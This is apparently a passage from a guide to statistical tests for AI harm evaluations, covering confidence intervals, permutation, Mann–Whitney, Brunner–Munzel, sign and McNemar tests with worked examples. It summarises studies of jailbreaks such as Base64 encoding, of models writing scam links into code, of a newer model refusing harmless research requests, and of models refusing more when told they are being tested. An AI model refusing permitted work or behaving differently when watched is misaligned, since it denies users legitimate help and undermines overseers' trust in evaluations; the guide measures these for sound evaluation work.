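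If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of no failures in *n* independent prompts is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for *p* gives the *rule of three*, which says that after *n* prompts with no failures, the 95% upper limit for the failure rate is about 3/*n*. For 500 prompts, the limit is 0.6%. This is slightly lower than the upper ends of the two-sided intervals (0.74% for Clopper–Pearson and 0.76% for Wilson) because it is one-sided.

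The rule also works for fractional scores between 0 and 1. Average harm can't exceed the share of answers scoring above 0, so if all 500 sampled answers score 0, the upper limit on average harm is also 0.006.

Four models had no failures on Anthropic's 300 election-related requests. By the rule of three, their true failure rates could still be as high as 1%, above the 0.67% observed for Claude Fable 5. In a 500-prompt test with about 31 prompts for each of 16 kinds of harm, the upper limit for a kind with no failures is more than 9%.

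Here *n* should be the number of independent prompts, because prompts that produce harm every time may be missing from the sample. Ten harmless answers to each of 500 prompts therefore still give a cautious limit of 3/500.

### How the intervals performed in simulations

Arawjo tested these methods on simulated evaluations with 10 to 100 prompts. For yes/no scores, the simulations used 12 true pass rates from 2% to 98%. For scores between 0 and 1, they used 14 distributions, including symmetric, two-peaked and extremely skewed ones, and one in which 70% of scores were zero. Arawjo generated 2,000 data sets for each combination of distribution and sample size and counted how often each method's 95% interval contained the true mean. The results below are for one model's scores between 0 and 1.

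| Interval | Average coverage | Worst case | 15 prompts | 100 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit-t | 95.1% | 90.4% | 95.4% | 95.1% |
| Ordinary t | 91.4% | 37.6% | 87.9% | 94.0% |
| BCa bootstrap | 91.8% | 34.5% | 87.4% | 94.7% |
| Studentised bootstrap | 91.8% | 32.7% | 88.8% | 94.9% |
| Percentile bootstrap | 90.7% | 37.4% | 86.2% | 94.0% |

The t interval and the three bootstraps are built differently, yet their worst cases are within five percentage points of each other. This is probably because all four intervals have zero width when every score in a sample is the same. Arawjo's logit-t switches to a Clopper–Pearson interval for such samples, which probably explains much of its advantage in the worst case. An analyst who copies the log-odds formula without the switch shouldn't expect the same protection.

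The yes/no results fit this explanation. The t interval averaged 83.7% coverage and fell to 16.6% at worst. At a 2% failure rate, a sample of ten prompts has an 18% chance of containing any failures, and if it contains none, the t interval is a single point. The Wilson interval averaged 95.3% coverage with a worst case of 90.8%, and the Clopper–Pearson interval averaged 97.6% with a worst case of 95.0%.

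Bootstraps did badly for other reasons too. A resample can contain only scores that are already in the sample, so it can't include the worst answers if the sample missed them. *What Teachers Should Know about the Bootstrap* adds that the percentile interval is too narrow in small samples even when scores are normally distributed, because it behaves like a t interval that uses the normal multiplier and a slightly underestimated standard deviation.

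The studentised bootstrap, the best method on exponential data, was the worst on yes/no scores, averaging 74.5%. It divides by the standard error of each resample, which is zero if the resample contains no failures. This happens in 13% of resamples when there are two failures in 100 prompts. It almost never happens with Model B's ten failures in 500, so the method is much safer for that model. Arawjo warns against bootstrap intervals for fewer than 100 prompts, but the number of failures matters at least as much as the number of prompts.

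One variant, the *smoothed bootstrap*, adds a little random noise to each resampled score. Arawjo found that its intervals contained the true average about as often as they should on 1–5 ratings and fractional scores, but became too wide as samples grew. The noise also turns many zeros into impossible negative harm scores.

Research on search engines supports this. In *Computing confidence intervals for common IR measures*, Soboroff found that standard and bootstrap intervals had excellent coverage except when retrieval performance was abysmal. A search engine performing that badly scores close to zero on most queries, as a safe model does on a harm test.

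For paired differences between two models with scores from 0 to 1, Arawjo found that the ordinary t interval and the logit-t interval had nearly the same average coverage (94.9% and 95.0%). Coverage for both fell to 86.7% at worst. The percentile and BCa bootstraps averaged 93.4% and 93.1%.

This result is less reassuring for harm scores than it looks, because Arawjo gave both simulated models the same shape of distribution and shifted one to create a difference. Subtracting the scores therefore cancelled much of the skew. It wouldn't do the same here, because Model A's failures are mild and Model B's are severe. The simulated scores also had a smaller share of zeros than the harm scores, which are 90% zeros for one model and 98% for the other.

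Paired yes/no scores were the hardest case. The percentile bootstrap averaged 78.1% coverage and fell to 1.0% at worst, while Bonett–Price averaged 97.9% and never dropped below 91.7%. Bowyer and colleagues recommend Bayesian and classical alternatives to normal-theory intervals, and Arawjo tested their Bayesian method for paired data. Its coverage averaged 97.4%, with a worst case of 89.0%, and deteriorated with more than about 125 prompts. A modified normal-theory interval was narrower than Bonett–Price and averaged 96.2%, but Arawjo rejected it because its coverage fell to 80% in one case.

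### Intervals with guaranteed coverage

Of the intervals for fractional scores mentioned so far, only the interval of ±0.061 guarantees at least 95% coverage for any independent scores between 0 and 1. It comes from a 1963 inequality by Wassily Hoeffding. Its width shrinks at the best possible rate as prompts are added, according to *On the near-optimality of betting confidence sets for bounded means* (2023), but it ignores the scores' variance, which is small when most scores are zero.

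An *empirical Bernstein* interval estimates the variance from the data. In a common version, the margin either side of the mean is

√(2*s*² log(4/0.05) / *n*) + 7 log(4/0.05) / (3(*n* − 1)),

where *s* is the sample standard deviation. For Model B the two terms are 0.019 and 0.020, so the upper limit is 0.059, compared with 0.081 for Hoeffding. The second term depends only on the number of prompts, and it disappears quickly as more are added. The first never becomes as small as the normal-theory margin. *Empirical Bernstein and betting confidence intervals for randomized quasi-Monte Carlo* (2025) gives its large-sample multiplier as √(2 log(4/0.05)), which is 2.96 rather than 1.96.

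*Betting intervals* are usually much narrower. In *Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting* (2020), Waudby-Smith and Ramdas test each candidate mean *m* with a game. A gambler starts with $1, and each score *x* multiplies the gambler's money by 1 + λ(*x* − *m*). The gambler must choose the stake λ before seeing *x*, and can't stake enough to go into debt. If *m* is the true mean, the game is fair and the expected amount stays at $1. The chance of reaching $20 is then at most 5%, so the test rejects *m* if the gambler reaches $20. The interval contains every *m* that the test doesn't reject.

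A hedged version splits the dollar between two gamblers, one betting that scores will average above *m* and the other that they will average below it. Suppose the analyst fixes the gamblers' stakes in advance at 1 and −0.5. To test whether Model B's true mean could be 0.05, the second gambler starts with 50 cents. Each zero multiplies that by 1.025, and each harmful answer multiplies it by 0.525. After 490 zeros and ten harmful answers, the gambler has about $143, so the analyst rejects 0.05. Testing other candidate means the same way gives an interval of 0.0065 to 0.042.

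That is wider than the logit-t interval of 0.0108 to 0.0368, but its coverage is guaranteed at any sample size. Practical versions adjust the stakes using earlier scores. *STaR-Bets* (2025) argues that many existing rules for setting stakes are designed for the wrong goal in small samples, because they aim to do nearly as well as the best fixed stake. It proposes a new rule to make the intervals tighter.

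The evidence of a difference between the two models remains weak. A bettor wagering against a true difference of zero would turn $1 into only about $5.50, even with the best fixed stake chosen in hindsight.

### The paired permutation test

A *permutation test* can give a p-value for the average difference without assuming a normal curve. Its null hypothesis is that the two models are interchangeable on each prompt. If so, the two scores on any prompt were just as likely to occur the other way around, which would reverse the sign of their difference.

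The analyst flips the signs of the 500 differences at random, recalculates the mean, and repeats this many times. The one-sided p-value is (*x* + 1) / (*r* + 1), where *r* is the number of repetitions and *x* is the number of repetitions with a mean at least as large as the observed one. Adding 1 prevents a p-value of zero. The two-sided p-value is twice the smaller of the two one-sided p-values. *What Teachers Should Know about the Bootstrap* recommends 10,000 repetitions for routine use.

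For the 500 prompts, the two-sided p-value is 0.13, close to the t-test's 0.12. The 440 ties have no effect because reversing the sign of zero changes nothing. Model B's ten severe failures mostly determine the p-value. Matching the observed gap usually requires at least eight of those ten differences to come out positive, which happens about 5% of the time.

If the models are interchangeable, the permutation test's false-positive rate is at most 5% at any sample size. But interchangeability is a stricter condition than equal average harm. If Model A's fifty harmful answers scored 0.2 instead of 0.1, the two averages would be equal, but the models would still fail in different ways. Flipping signs doesn't change the size of any difference, so in large samples the permutation test measures the gap between the averages against almost the same standard error as the t-test. Its errors are therefore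 about as lopsided as the t-test's when the averages are equal but the models aren't interchangeable.

In Arawjo's simulations with fractional scores, the permutation test had a false-positive rate of 4.8% and the paired t-test had a rate of 4.9%, with almost identical power. For the trials on real benchmark results, Arawjo created cases with no difference by randomly swapping the two models' scores on each item. This swapping makes the permutation test's null hypothesis true by design, so those trials don't cover cases where two models have equal averages but different kinds of failure.

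If the models answer separate prompts, the analyst shuffles the model labels among all the scores instead, and the null hypothesis is that both sets of scores come from the same distribution. Neither version directly produces a confidence interval. Analysts can get one by assuming that the two models' score distributions differ only by a constant shift, but if both models score exactly 0 on most prompts, this assumption can hold only when the shift is zero.

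## The Mann–Whitney test for two separate sets of prompts

Evaluators can't always give both models the same prompts. If a company sends half its live traffic to an old model and half to a new one, each model answers different requests. An analyst can compare two such sets without averaging the scores by using the *Mann–Whitney test*, which compares every answer from one model with every answer from the other. Suppose that Model A and Model B had each answered a different set of 500 prompts and received the same scores as before.

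### Counting wins and ties

The test compares each of Model A's answers with each of Model B's. Model A gets one point when its answer has the higher harm score and half a point when the scores tie. The test statistic, *U*, is Model A's total.

| Model A's score | Model B's score | Pairs | Share of pairs | Points for Model A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0 | 50 × 490 = 24,500 | 9.8% | 24,500 |
| 0 or 0.1 | 1.0 | 500 × 10 = 5,000 | 2.0% | 0 |
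| 0 | 0 | 450 × 490 = 220,500 | 88.2% | 110,250 |

Model A's *U* is 134,750. Dividing it by the 250,000 pairs of answers, one from each model, gives 0.539. This estimates the chance that a random answer from Model A scores higher than a random answer from Model B, with ties split equally. The figure for Model B is 0.461, the 46.1% calculated earlier.

Ranks give the same result with less counting. When all 1,000 scores are sorted together, the 940 zeros share rank 470.5, the fifty scores of 0.1 share rank 965.5 and the ten scores of 1.0 share rank 995.5. Model A's ranks add up to 260,000. Subtracting the lowest total that 500 answers could have, 1 + 2 + … + 500 = 125,250, leaves 134,750. In 1945 Frank Wilcoxon proposed a test based on the rank total, and Mann and Whitney introduced *U* two years later, according to Significance's *How Frank Wilcoxon helped statisticians walk the non parametric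 path*. The test is therefore also called the Wilcoxon rank-sum test, which is easy to confuse with the Wilcoxon signed-rank test for paired scores.

When most scores are zero, *U* mainly measures how often the models fail. If *f*_A and *f*_B are the shares of answers scoring above 0, then

P(*a* > *b*) − P(*b* > *a*) = *f*_A − *f*_B + *f*_A × *f*_B × *d*.

Here *d* is the share of pairs in which Model A's answer is worse minus the share in which Model B's is, counting only pairs in which both answers are harmful. For the invented models, every harmful answer from Model B is worse than every harmful answer from Model A, so *d* is −1 and the formula gives 0.10 − 0.02 + 0.10 × 0.02 × (−1) = 0.078. This difference in severity changes the result by only 0.002.

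### The tie correction

If both models' scores came from the same distribution, *U* would average half the number of pairs, or 125,000. Its variance would be

Var(*U*) = (*n*_A × *n*_B / 12) × (*N* + 1 − Σ(*t*³ − *t*) / (*N*(*N* − 1))),

where *n*_A and *n*_B are the numbers of answers from each model, *N* is their total and *t* is the number of answers in each tied group. The tied groups here contain 940, 50 and 10 answers, so the sum divided by *N*(*N* − 1) is 831.5. Subtracting it from 1,001 leaves 169.5.

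| Calculation | Standard error of *U* | *z* | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the tie correction | 4,567 | 2.1 | 0.03 |
| With the tie correction | 1,879 | 5.2 | 0.0000002 |

The *z* value is the number of standard errors between *U* and 125,000. *Group sequential methods for the Mann-Whitney parameter* writes the same variance in terms of the spread of the ranks, which clarifies the reason for the correction. Ties reduce this spread, so *U* varies less from run to run than it would with untied scores.

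Analysts should check that their software makes this correction. notstatschat's *Assumptions and testing* (2015) discusses a comparison of 11 statistics packages that sometimes gave different results for the Mann–Whitney test, mainly because they treated ties differently. The example data came from an experiment on rats in which 19 of the 24 measurements were identical. The original researchers ruled out a t-test for such data, but the post argues that a rank test isn't very attractive either.

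Even with the correction, the p-value relies on a normal curve, which is inaccurate when there are few harmful answers. Suppose one model gives five harmful answers in 500 and the other gives none. The formula produces a p-value of 0.025, but shuffling the model labels, as in the permutation test, gives 0.062, because all five harmful answers would fall under the same label about 6% of the time by chance. An analyst with only a handful of harmful answers should therefore use the shuffled version, however many prompts there are.

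### Equal means, same test result

On these separate prompts, Model B's mean harm score is 0.010 higher than Model A's, and a t-test gives a p-value of 0.12. The Mann–Whitney test gives very strong evidence that Model A tends to score higher, even though its mean is half of Model B's.

If the grader had given Model B's ten harmful answers 0.5 instead of 1.0, both models would have a mean of 0.01, and the t-test's p-value would be 1. The Mann–Whitney result wouldn't change, because 0.5 is still higher than 0.1 and every pair would have the same winner. If these were the two models' true score distributions, the Mann–Whitney test would give a significant result in more than 99% of runs with 500 prompts per model, even though the models' average harm is equal.

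The test can also miss a large difference in average harm. Suppose each model gave only ten harmful answers, scoring 0.1 each for Model A and 1.0 each for Model B. Model B's mean would be ten times as high, and a t-test would give a p-value of 0.004. The Mann–Whitney p-value would be 0.96, because the two models fail equally often. More prompts might not help, because if the true failure rates were 2.04% for Model A and 2% for Model B, each model would have the same chance of scoring higher.

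### Three null hypotheses

The result in the equal-means example is a false positive under some null hypotheses but not others. Fay and Proschan (2010), in *Wilcoxon-Mann-Whitney or t-test*, point out that the same test can be paired with many sets of hypotheses and assumptions, which they call *perspectives*. The p-value has a different meaning under each one.

A test is *valid* for a null hypothesis if its false-positive rate is no higher than intended. It is *consistent* if, for any difference between the models, its power approaches 100% as the sample grows.

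| Null hypothesis | True in the equal-means example? | What makes the test valid | Consistent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The distributions are equal | No | Independent answers | No |
| Each model has an equal chance of scoring higher | No | Independent answers, and equal chances occur only with equal distributions | Yes |
| The means are equal | Yes | Independent answers, and equal means occur only with equal distributions | No |

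The Mann–Whitney test needs the fewest assumptions when the null hypothesis is that the two distributions are equal. As in the permutation test, shuffling the model labels then gives a valid p-value at any sample size. But rejecting this hypothesis shows only that the distributions differ in some way, not that either model is safer. *Who gives Direction to Statistical Testing* (Schlag, 2015) surveyed 32 economics papers that used rank tests to claim that one method was better than another. All 32 did so without the extra assumptions this claim requires.

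Safety analysts usually want to know which model tends to score higher, so the more useful null hypothesis is that each model has an equal chance of scoring higher. However, this can be true of two models with different distributions, and the test then uses the wrong standard error for *U*. Suppose one model always scores 0.5, while another scores 0 half the time and 1 half the time. Both models have the same mean and an equal chance of scoring higher. In large samples of equal size, the true standard error is a third larger than the one the test uses, so the false-positive rate is about 14% instead of 5%. *Exact and Asymptotically Robust Permutation Tests* (Chung and Romano, 2013) shows that when analysts shuffle labels to test only whether a feature such as the mean or median is equal, rather than the whole distribution, the false-positive rate can be wrong even in large samples.

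In *Wilcoxon-Mann-Whitney Test of No Group Discrimination*, Grendár (2025) argues that textbooks are wrong to give equal distributions as the null hypothesis. Each of 10,000 simulated comparisons drew 1,000 values from each of two normal distributions with the same mean but standard deviations of 0.1 and 3. The estimated chance that a value from one distribution exceeds a value from the other averaged 0.50001, so the test statistic did not reflect the difference between the distributions. Grendár also cites a 1951 proof by David van Dantzig that the test is consistent only when values from one group are more likely to exceed values from the other than the reverse.

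Grendár is right that analysts shouldn't use the test to look for just any difference in distribution. But the usual p-value is still valid for the hypothesis of equal distributions, since a valid test doesn't have to detect every departure. The error is to calculate the p-value assuming equal distributions and then interpret it as a test of equal chances. In Grendár's simulation, the usual standard error is too small for testing equal chances, so the false-positive rate would be roughly 11%.

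This problem is minor when harmful answers are rare. If two models each fail on about 2% of prompts and are equally likely to score higher, the test's standard error is within a few per cent of the correct one, even if one model's failures are much more severe. Nearly all the variation then comes from the number of failures, which varies about equally for both models.

The Mann–Whitney test is least suitable for comparing means. The equal-means example shows that it isn't a valid test of means for distributions in general. It is valid if the analyst assumes that models with equal means also have equal distributions, a case Healy considers in *ExpEcon Methods*, lecture slides that work through Fay and Proschan's perspectives. Even then, it can miss a difference in means however large the sample, as it did when both models failed ten times. With a large enough sample, t-tests detect any such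 difference if the variances are finite.

### Why it isn't a test of medians

People often misread the test as a comparison of medians, as Thompson and Barber noted. Hart (2001) gave a similar warning in a medical journal, in *Mann-Whitney test is not just a test of medians*, but the mistake persists. *Randomized approaches for identifiability analysis and model reduction in fibrin polymerization kinetics*, a paper on blood clotting, says the test checks whether two samples come from distributions with the same median, but then correctly writes the null hypothesis as P(*X* < *Y*) = ½.

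*t-tests, non-parametric tests, and large studies* explains that the two hypotheses are the same if the distributions have the same shape and differ only in location. Otherwise the test can give a small p-value even when both the means and the medians are equal. In *Psychologists should use Brunner-Munzel's instead of Mann-Whitney's U test*, Karch (2021) simulated two distributions that each had a median of 0.5, but one had a longer upper half. The share of significant results rose towards 100% as the samples grew towards 1,000 per group.

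### The Brunner–Munzel test

The *Brunner–Munzel test* uses the same estimate of 0.539 but doesn't assume that the distributions are equal when it calculates the standard error. It works much like a t-test that allows the two groups to have different variances:

1. Give each answer from Model A a *placement*, which is the share of Model B's answers that score lower, with ties counted as half. Model A's zeros each get 0.49 and its harmful answers each get 0.98.
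2. Do the same for Model B's answers. Its zeros each get 0.45 and its harmful answers each get 1.
3. Calculate the variance of each model's placements, which is 0.0217 for Model A and 0.0059 for Model B.
4. Divide each variance by that model's number of answers, add the results and take the square root. The standard error is √(0.0217/500 + 0.0059/500) = 0.0074.
5. Divide the estimate's distance from one half by the standard error, which gives 0.039 / 0.0074 ≈ 5.2. Compare this with a t distribution.

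Model A's placements average 0.539, and they contain all the information in *U*. The 95% interval for the chance that Model A scores higher is 0.524 to 0.554. The Mann–Whitney test also gives a *z* of about 5.2, because the models answered equal numbers of prompts and most scores are zero.

The Mann–Whitney and Brunner–Munzel tests differ more when the spreads and sample sizes are unequal. Karch drew samples from normal distributions with the same mean and variances of 1 and 4, with one sample twice the size of the other. The Mann–Whitney test had a false-positive rate of about 9%, and larger samples did not reduce it. In a broader set of simulations, the Brunner–Munzel test's rate never exceeded 6%, while the Mann–Whitney test's reached 10.2% even at the largest sample size. When both tests were valid, their power was similar, although the Mann–Whitney test's was up to 10.3 percentage points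 higher on skewed data with unequal sample sizes. Karch recommends the Brunner–Munzel test by default.

*A New Approach to the Nonparametric Behrens–Fisher Problem With Compatible Confidence Intervals* (Schüürhuis, Konietschke and Brunner, 2025) identifies two weaknesses in the Brunner–Munzel test. The test produces too many false positives in small samples, especially with a significance threshold such as 0.005 instead of 0.05. Its confidence interval can also include impossible values. In an example with 17 observations, the interval runs from 0.55 to 1.05, although no probability can exceed 1.

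Their alternative builds the interval in the same way as the Wilson interval, so it stays between 0 and 1. It controlled false positives better in most simulations, but not with small samples of highly skewed scores on a five-point scale, where most scores fell into a few categories and the variance was hard to estimate. Harm scores often look like this, so every version of the test still needs a reasonable number of harmful answers. With 500 prompts per model, the new interval is almost identical to the Brunner–Munzel one.

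### Why the usual shift estimate is zero

Statistical software often reports a *shift estimate*, also called the Hodges–Lehmann estimate, alongside the Mann–Whitney test. It is the median of the differences between all pairs of answers, with one answer from each model in every pair. For the invented models, 88.2% of the 250,000 differences are 0, so the median is 0. An analyst could therefore see a shift of 0 next to a p-value of 0.0000002.

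Both numbers are correct. The shift estimate relies on the constant-shift assumption, which doesn't suit scores that are mostly 0. It differs from 0 only if one model scores higher in more than half of all pairs, which can't happen when both models usually score 0.

A better summary is the chance of scoring higher, with an interval. *Confidence intervals of the Mann-Whitney parameter* (Fay and Malinovsky, 2018) provides intervals designed to agree with the Mann–Whitney test's p-value. The analyst should also report the share of ties, because many ties keep the chance close to 50%. With 88.2% of pairs tied, the chance can only lie between 44.1% and 55.9%. The observed 53.9% therefore looks like a small difference, even though Model A has the higher score in 83% of the pairs that aren't tied.

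### A jailbreak study with paired prompts

In *A methodological analysis of prompt perturbations and their effect on attack success*, Machado, Macedo and colleagues (2025) used the Mann–Whitney test to study how small changes to a prompt affect a model's safety. They tested seven open models of up to 8 billion parameters on AdvBench, a public set of 520 harmful requests. They added or removed an instruction to be harmless, a template telling the model how to begin its answer, and a jailbreak such as encoding the request in Base64. A grader scored the answers from 1 to 5.

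Machado and colleagues deserve credit for testing their results, since they found statistical methods in only 10% of the 40 safety papers they reviewed. They chose the Mann–Whitney test because the scores were ordinal and not normally distributed. But every configuration used the same 520 requests, so the scores were paired. The Mann–Whitney test does not use this pairing and compares each score from one configuration with every score from the other.

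Their appendix shows how much ignoring the pairing can weaken a result. They repeated the experiment with a yes/no grader and used McNemar's test, which accounts for pairing. For one model, Zephyr-7b-sft-full, the instruction to be harmless reduced a jailbreak's success rate from 40% to 29%. McNemar's test gave a p-value of about 10⁻¹⁰. Treating the two sets of answers as separate, as a Mann–Whitney test would, gives about 0.0002. An analyst who ignored the pairing would need roughly three times as many prompts to match the paired result.

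Ignoring the pairing probably made the main results too cautious, because a request that succeeds in one configuration is more likely to succeed in another. The significant findings are therefore unlikely to be due to this mistake, and many of the differences are very large. Some of the nonsignificant results may be real differences that the test missed.

The test also doesn't match the quantity Machado and colleagues report. They define an attack as successful if the answer scores 3 or higher, and their hypotheses are about the success rate. The Mann–Whitney test uses the full 1–5 scale, so it could give a significant result if many answers moved from 1 to 2, even if the success rate stayed the same.

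A p-value also doesn't show the direction of a difference. One of the paper's main tables lists success rates for the model Vicuna of 8 with Base64 and 0.57 without a jailbreak, with a p-value of 2.6 × 10⁻⁶⁵. The 0.57 almost certainly means 57%, the rate the appendix gives for the same model and settings. Rates of 8% and 0.57% on 520 prompts could not produce such a small p-value. Encoding the requests therefore made Vicuna much less likely to give a harmful answer, perhaps because it couldn't decode them, although the table appears to show the opposite. Reporting the chance of a higher score next to each p-value would have made the direction clear.

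### When to use it

The Mann–Whitney test suits two separate sets of independent answers when the grader's scale is ordinal and nobody can justify severity weights. It is appropriate when the analyst wants to know which model tends to score higher, not which has the greater total harm or the worst answers. The 1–5 scores from a jailbreak test meet these conditions if each model receives different prompts and harmful answers are common. The Brunner–Munzel version is normally the better choice because the models' scores may have different spreads.

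The Mann–Whitney test adds little when nearly all scores are zero. Comparing the invented models' failure rates (10% and 2%) directly gives a *z* of 5.3, while the Mann–Whitney test gives 5.2. The failure rates are also much easier to understand than a 53.9% chance of scoring higher, and they don't imply that the comparison accounts for severity.

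## The sign, McNemar and Wilcoxon tests for shared prompts

In the original 500-prompt data set, both models answered the same prompts, so an analyst can use paired tests. The *sign test* uses only the direction of the difference between the two scores on each prompt, and *McNemar's test* does the same for yes/no scores. The *Wilcoxon signed-rank test* also uses how the differences rank by size.

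### Counting which model did worse

The sign test has three steps:

1. Drop the prompts on which the two scores tie. This removes 440 of the 500 and leaves 60.
2. Count how often each model has the higher harm score. Model A does on 50 prompts and Model B on 10.
3. Calculate how often 60 tosses of a fair coin would split at least as unevenly as 50 to 10.

If neither model tended to score higher, each of the 60 prompts would be equally likely to go against either model. The chance that exactly *k* of them go against Model B is then C(60, *k*) / 2⁶⁰, where C(60, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* prompts from 60. Adding these chances for *k* from 0 to 10 and doubling the total gives a p-value of about 0.0000002.

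This is very strong evidence that Model A does worse on more prompts, but not evidence about average harm, which is twice as high for Model B.

John Arbuthnott used the sign test in 1710 on the births of boys and girls, according to *A Trinomial Test for Paired Data When There are Many Ties* (Bian, McAleer and Wong, 2010). The paper describes the test as a way to compare medians, which is misleading for harm scores. The median of the 500 differences is exactly 0, yet the p-value is tiny, because the test checks only whether the untied prompts split evenly between the two models.

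### McNemar's test is the sign test for yes/no scores

If a grader marks answers only as harmful (1) or harmless (0), the difference between the two models' scores on a prompt can only be −1, 0 or 1. Let *b* be the number of prompts on which only Model A's answer is harmful, and *c* the number on which only Model B's is. The exact version of McNemar's test compares *b* with the number of heads in *b* + *c* tosses of a fair coin, which is the same calculation as the sign test.

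There is also a large-sample version, which divides the difference between the counts by its standard error:

*z* = (*b* − *c*) / √(*b* + *c*).

Many papers report *z*² and call it a chi-squared statistic. With counts of 50 and 10, *z* is 40 / √60 = 5.2.

With fractional scores, the choice of threshold can reverse the result, as it did for the Bonett–Price intervals. Raising the threshold from 0 to 0.5 changes the counts from 50 and 10 to 0 and 10. The exact p-value is then 2 / 2¹⁰ = 0.002, and Model B now fails more often.

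### The mid-p version for small counts

When two models disagree on only a few prompts, the exact test can produce only a few different p-values. Suppose a developer's patch fixes five of Model B's ten failures and causes no new ones. The exact p-value is 2 / 2⁵ = 0.0625, which is above the usual 0.05 threshold however many prompts the evaluators used. Reaching that threshold takes at least six disagreements, and if there are only six, they must all be in the same direction.

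The *mid-p* version makes the test less strict by counting only half the probability of the observed split in each tail. For unequal counts,

mid-p = exact two-sided p − chance of the observed split.

For the patch, this gives 0.0625 − 0.03125 = 0.03125.

*The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data* (Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake, 2013) gives an example of 21 children tested for oversensitive airways before and after a stem cell transplant. Seven children had the problem only after the transplant, and one had it only before. The p-value is 0.070 with the exact McNemar test, 0.039 with the mid-p version and 0.034 with the large-sample version.

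Fagerland and colleagues advise against the exact test because it is too cautious. The mid-p version is not mathematically guaranteed to keep the false-positive rate below 5%, but it did so in all 9,595 scenarios they checked. *TRIAGE* (2026), a guide to evaluating clinical AI, also describes mid-p as often preferred for small to moderate samples.

### When one word changes the request

Misra, Okite and Mihalcea (2026), in *Beyond Prompt Heuristics*, used the exact test to study how models recommend films and TV series to teenagers. They wrote two versions of each of 75 requests, replacing a harmless word such as "engaging" in one version with "naughty", "explicit" or "vulgar" in the other. Both versions told the model that the user was a teen. A language-model grader judged whether each reply was suitable for teenagers.

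When the request included the word "naughty", the share of unsuitable replies from Claude Haiku 4.5 fell from 60% to 44%. The verdict changed from unsuitable to suitable on 24 requests and from suitable to unsuitable on 12. Misra and colleagues report an exact p-value of 0.065, which is not significant at the 0.05 level, but the mid-p value for the same counts is significant at 0.047. The Bonett–Price interval for the drop runs from 0.3 to 30.9 percentage points.

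The evidence is almost equally strong with either version of the test, so the analyst should choose one before seeing the counts. Misra and colleagues ran 18 of these tests, so a single p-value just below 0.05 would be weak evidence.

The reported counts of changes in each direction show differences that the overall rates hide. With "vulgar", the model's share of unsuitable replies rose only from 60.0% to 62.7% (p = 0.86), but the verdict changed on 34 of the 75 requests, 18 for the worse and 16 for the better. McNemar's test checks only whether those two numbers differ, so a high p-value doesn't show that the model treated the two versions alike. Random variation between answers may still explain some of the 34 changes.

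### When a refusal counts as safe

*Scam2Prompt* (Chen, Saba and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models put links to scam sites into the code they write. Its benchmark has 1,377 ordinary programming requests, all of which had led four earlier models to produce malicious links. Among seven newer models, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro produced malicious links on 12.9% of the requests and OpenAI's GPT-5 on 22.0%.

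GPT-5 alone produced a malicious link on 216 requests, and Gemini alone did on 91. McNemar's chi-squared statistic is (216 − 91)² / (216 + 91) = 50.9, for a p-value of about 10⁻¹². GPT-5's rate is 9.1 percentage points higher, with a confidence interval from 6.6 to 11.5.

This comparison counts a blocked request as safe, and content filters blocked 553 of Gemini's requests but only 24 of GPT-5's. Chen and colleagues therefore repeated the test on the 637 requests for which all seven models wrote code. The chi-squared statistic dropped to 3.17 (p = 0.075), which, together with the published totals, implies counts of 80 and 59.

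The interval for the difference runs from −0.3 to 6.9 points, so GPT-5 could be noticeably worse on these requests. Chen and colleagues' description of the two models as effectively tied is therefore too strong.

The two analyses also estimate different quantities. The full comparison better measures how often each product causes this harm, because a user whose request is blocked receives no scam link. The smaller one covers only the code the models write when they answer. It also leaves out every request that any of the other five models failed to complete, so the result for Gemini and GPT-5 depends partly on models that aren't being compared.

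### When each prompt has several answers

Repeated answers to the same prompt also make sign and McNemar tests overstate the evidence. *RefusalBench* (2026) compared versions of Anthropic's Claude Opus on 141 biology prompts, with five answers to each. In 112 pairs of answers, version 4.7 refused where version 4.6 had not, and the reverse happened in one pair. McNemar's test on these pairs gives a p-value of about 4 × 10⁻²⁵.

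The benchmark also gives a result for each prompt, based on the majority verdict from its five answers. Version 4.7 refused 23 prompts that version 4.6 had not, and none changed in the other direction. The exact p-value is 2 / 2²³, or about 0.0000002. Those 23 prompts account for almost all of the 112 changes, so all five answers to a prompt usually changed together, and the repeats added very little independent evidence.

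The conclusion is the same in both analyses, but it might differ if the effect were smaller. Majority voting also hides any change that doesn't cross the halfway point. For example, if a model's harmful answers to a prompt rise from none in five to two in five, the majority verdict is still "harmless".

The direction of a change also doesn't show by itself whether the model improved. Of the 23 newly refused prompts, 21 were harmless research requests, so *RefusalBench* treats the increase in refusals as a step backwards.

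### What the 440 ties contribute

The sign test is still valid when ties are dropped. If the two models are equally likely to score higher on a prompt, the untied prompts should split like fair coin tosses, however many there are. But the p-value then doesn't depend on how many prompts were tied, as the table below shows for a 50–10 split in tests of different sizes.

| Prompts in the test | Ties | Sign test p-value | Net difference | 95% interval |
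|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 0 | 0.0000002 | 67% | 46% to 84% |
| 500 | 440 | 0.0000002 | 8% | 5% to 11% |
| 50,000 | 49,940 | 0.0000002 | 0.08% | 0.05% to 0.11% |

The *net difference* is the share of prompts on which Model A scores higher minus the share on which Model B does. For the 500-prompt data set, it is (50 − 10) / 500 = 8%. The analyst should report this figure and its interval next to the p-value. The intervals in the table use the Bonett–Price method, which works here because each prompt has three possible outcomes (A higher, B higher or a tie), as with yes/no scores.

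Garg, Mitra and colleagues (2026) follow this practice in *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English*. They tested whether four models refuse more requests when a note tells them they are in a safety evaluation. They write that prompts with the same label in both conditions "carry no information about the cue". Those prompts don't indicate the direction of the effect, but they do affect the estimate of its size, so the tables also give the net change across all the prompts.

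When a note in Kannada told Google's Gemma 3 27B that it was being tested, its responses to ten of 199 harmful prompts changed to refusals and none changed the other way. The refusal rate rose by 5.0 percentage points (exact p = 0.002).

The other result comes from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B in Tamil. Garg and colleagues compared a note saying that a safety team would review the model's replies with one saying only that they were being logged. The model refused 22 prompts only with the safety-review note and 10 only with the logging note. The net increase in refusals, 6.0 points, was slightly larger than in the first result, but the p-value was 0.050. The 10 changes in the opposite direction make it harder to rule out chance. After a correction for running 24 tests, the p-value is 0.006 for the first result and 0.65 for this one.

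### Tests that keep the ties

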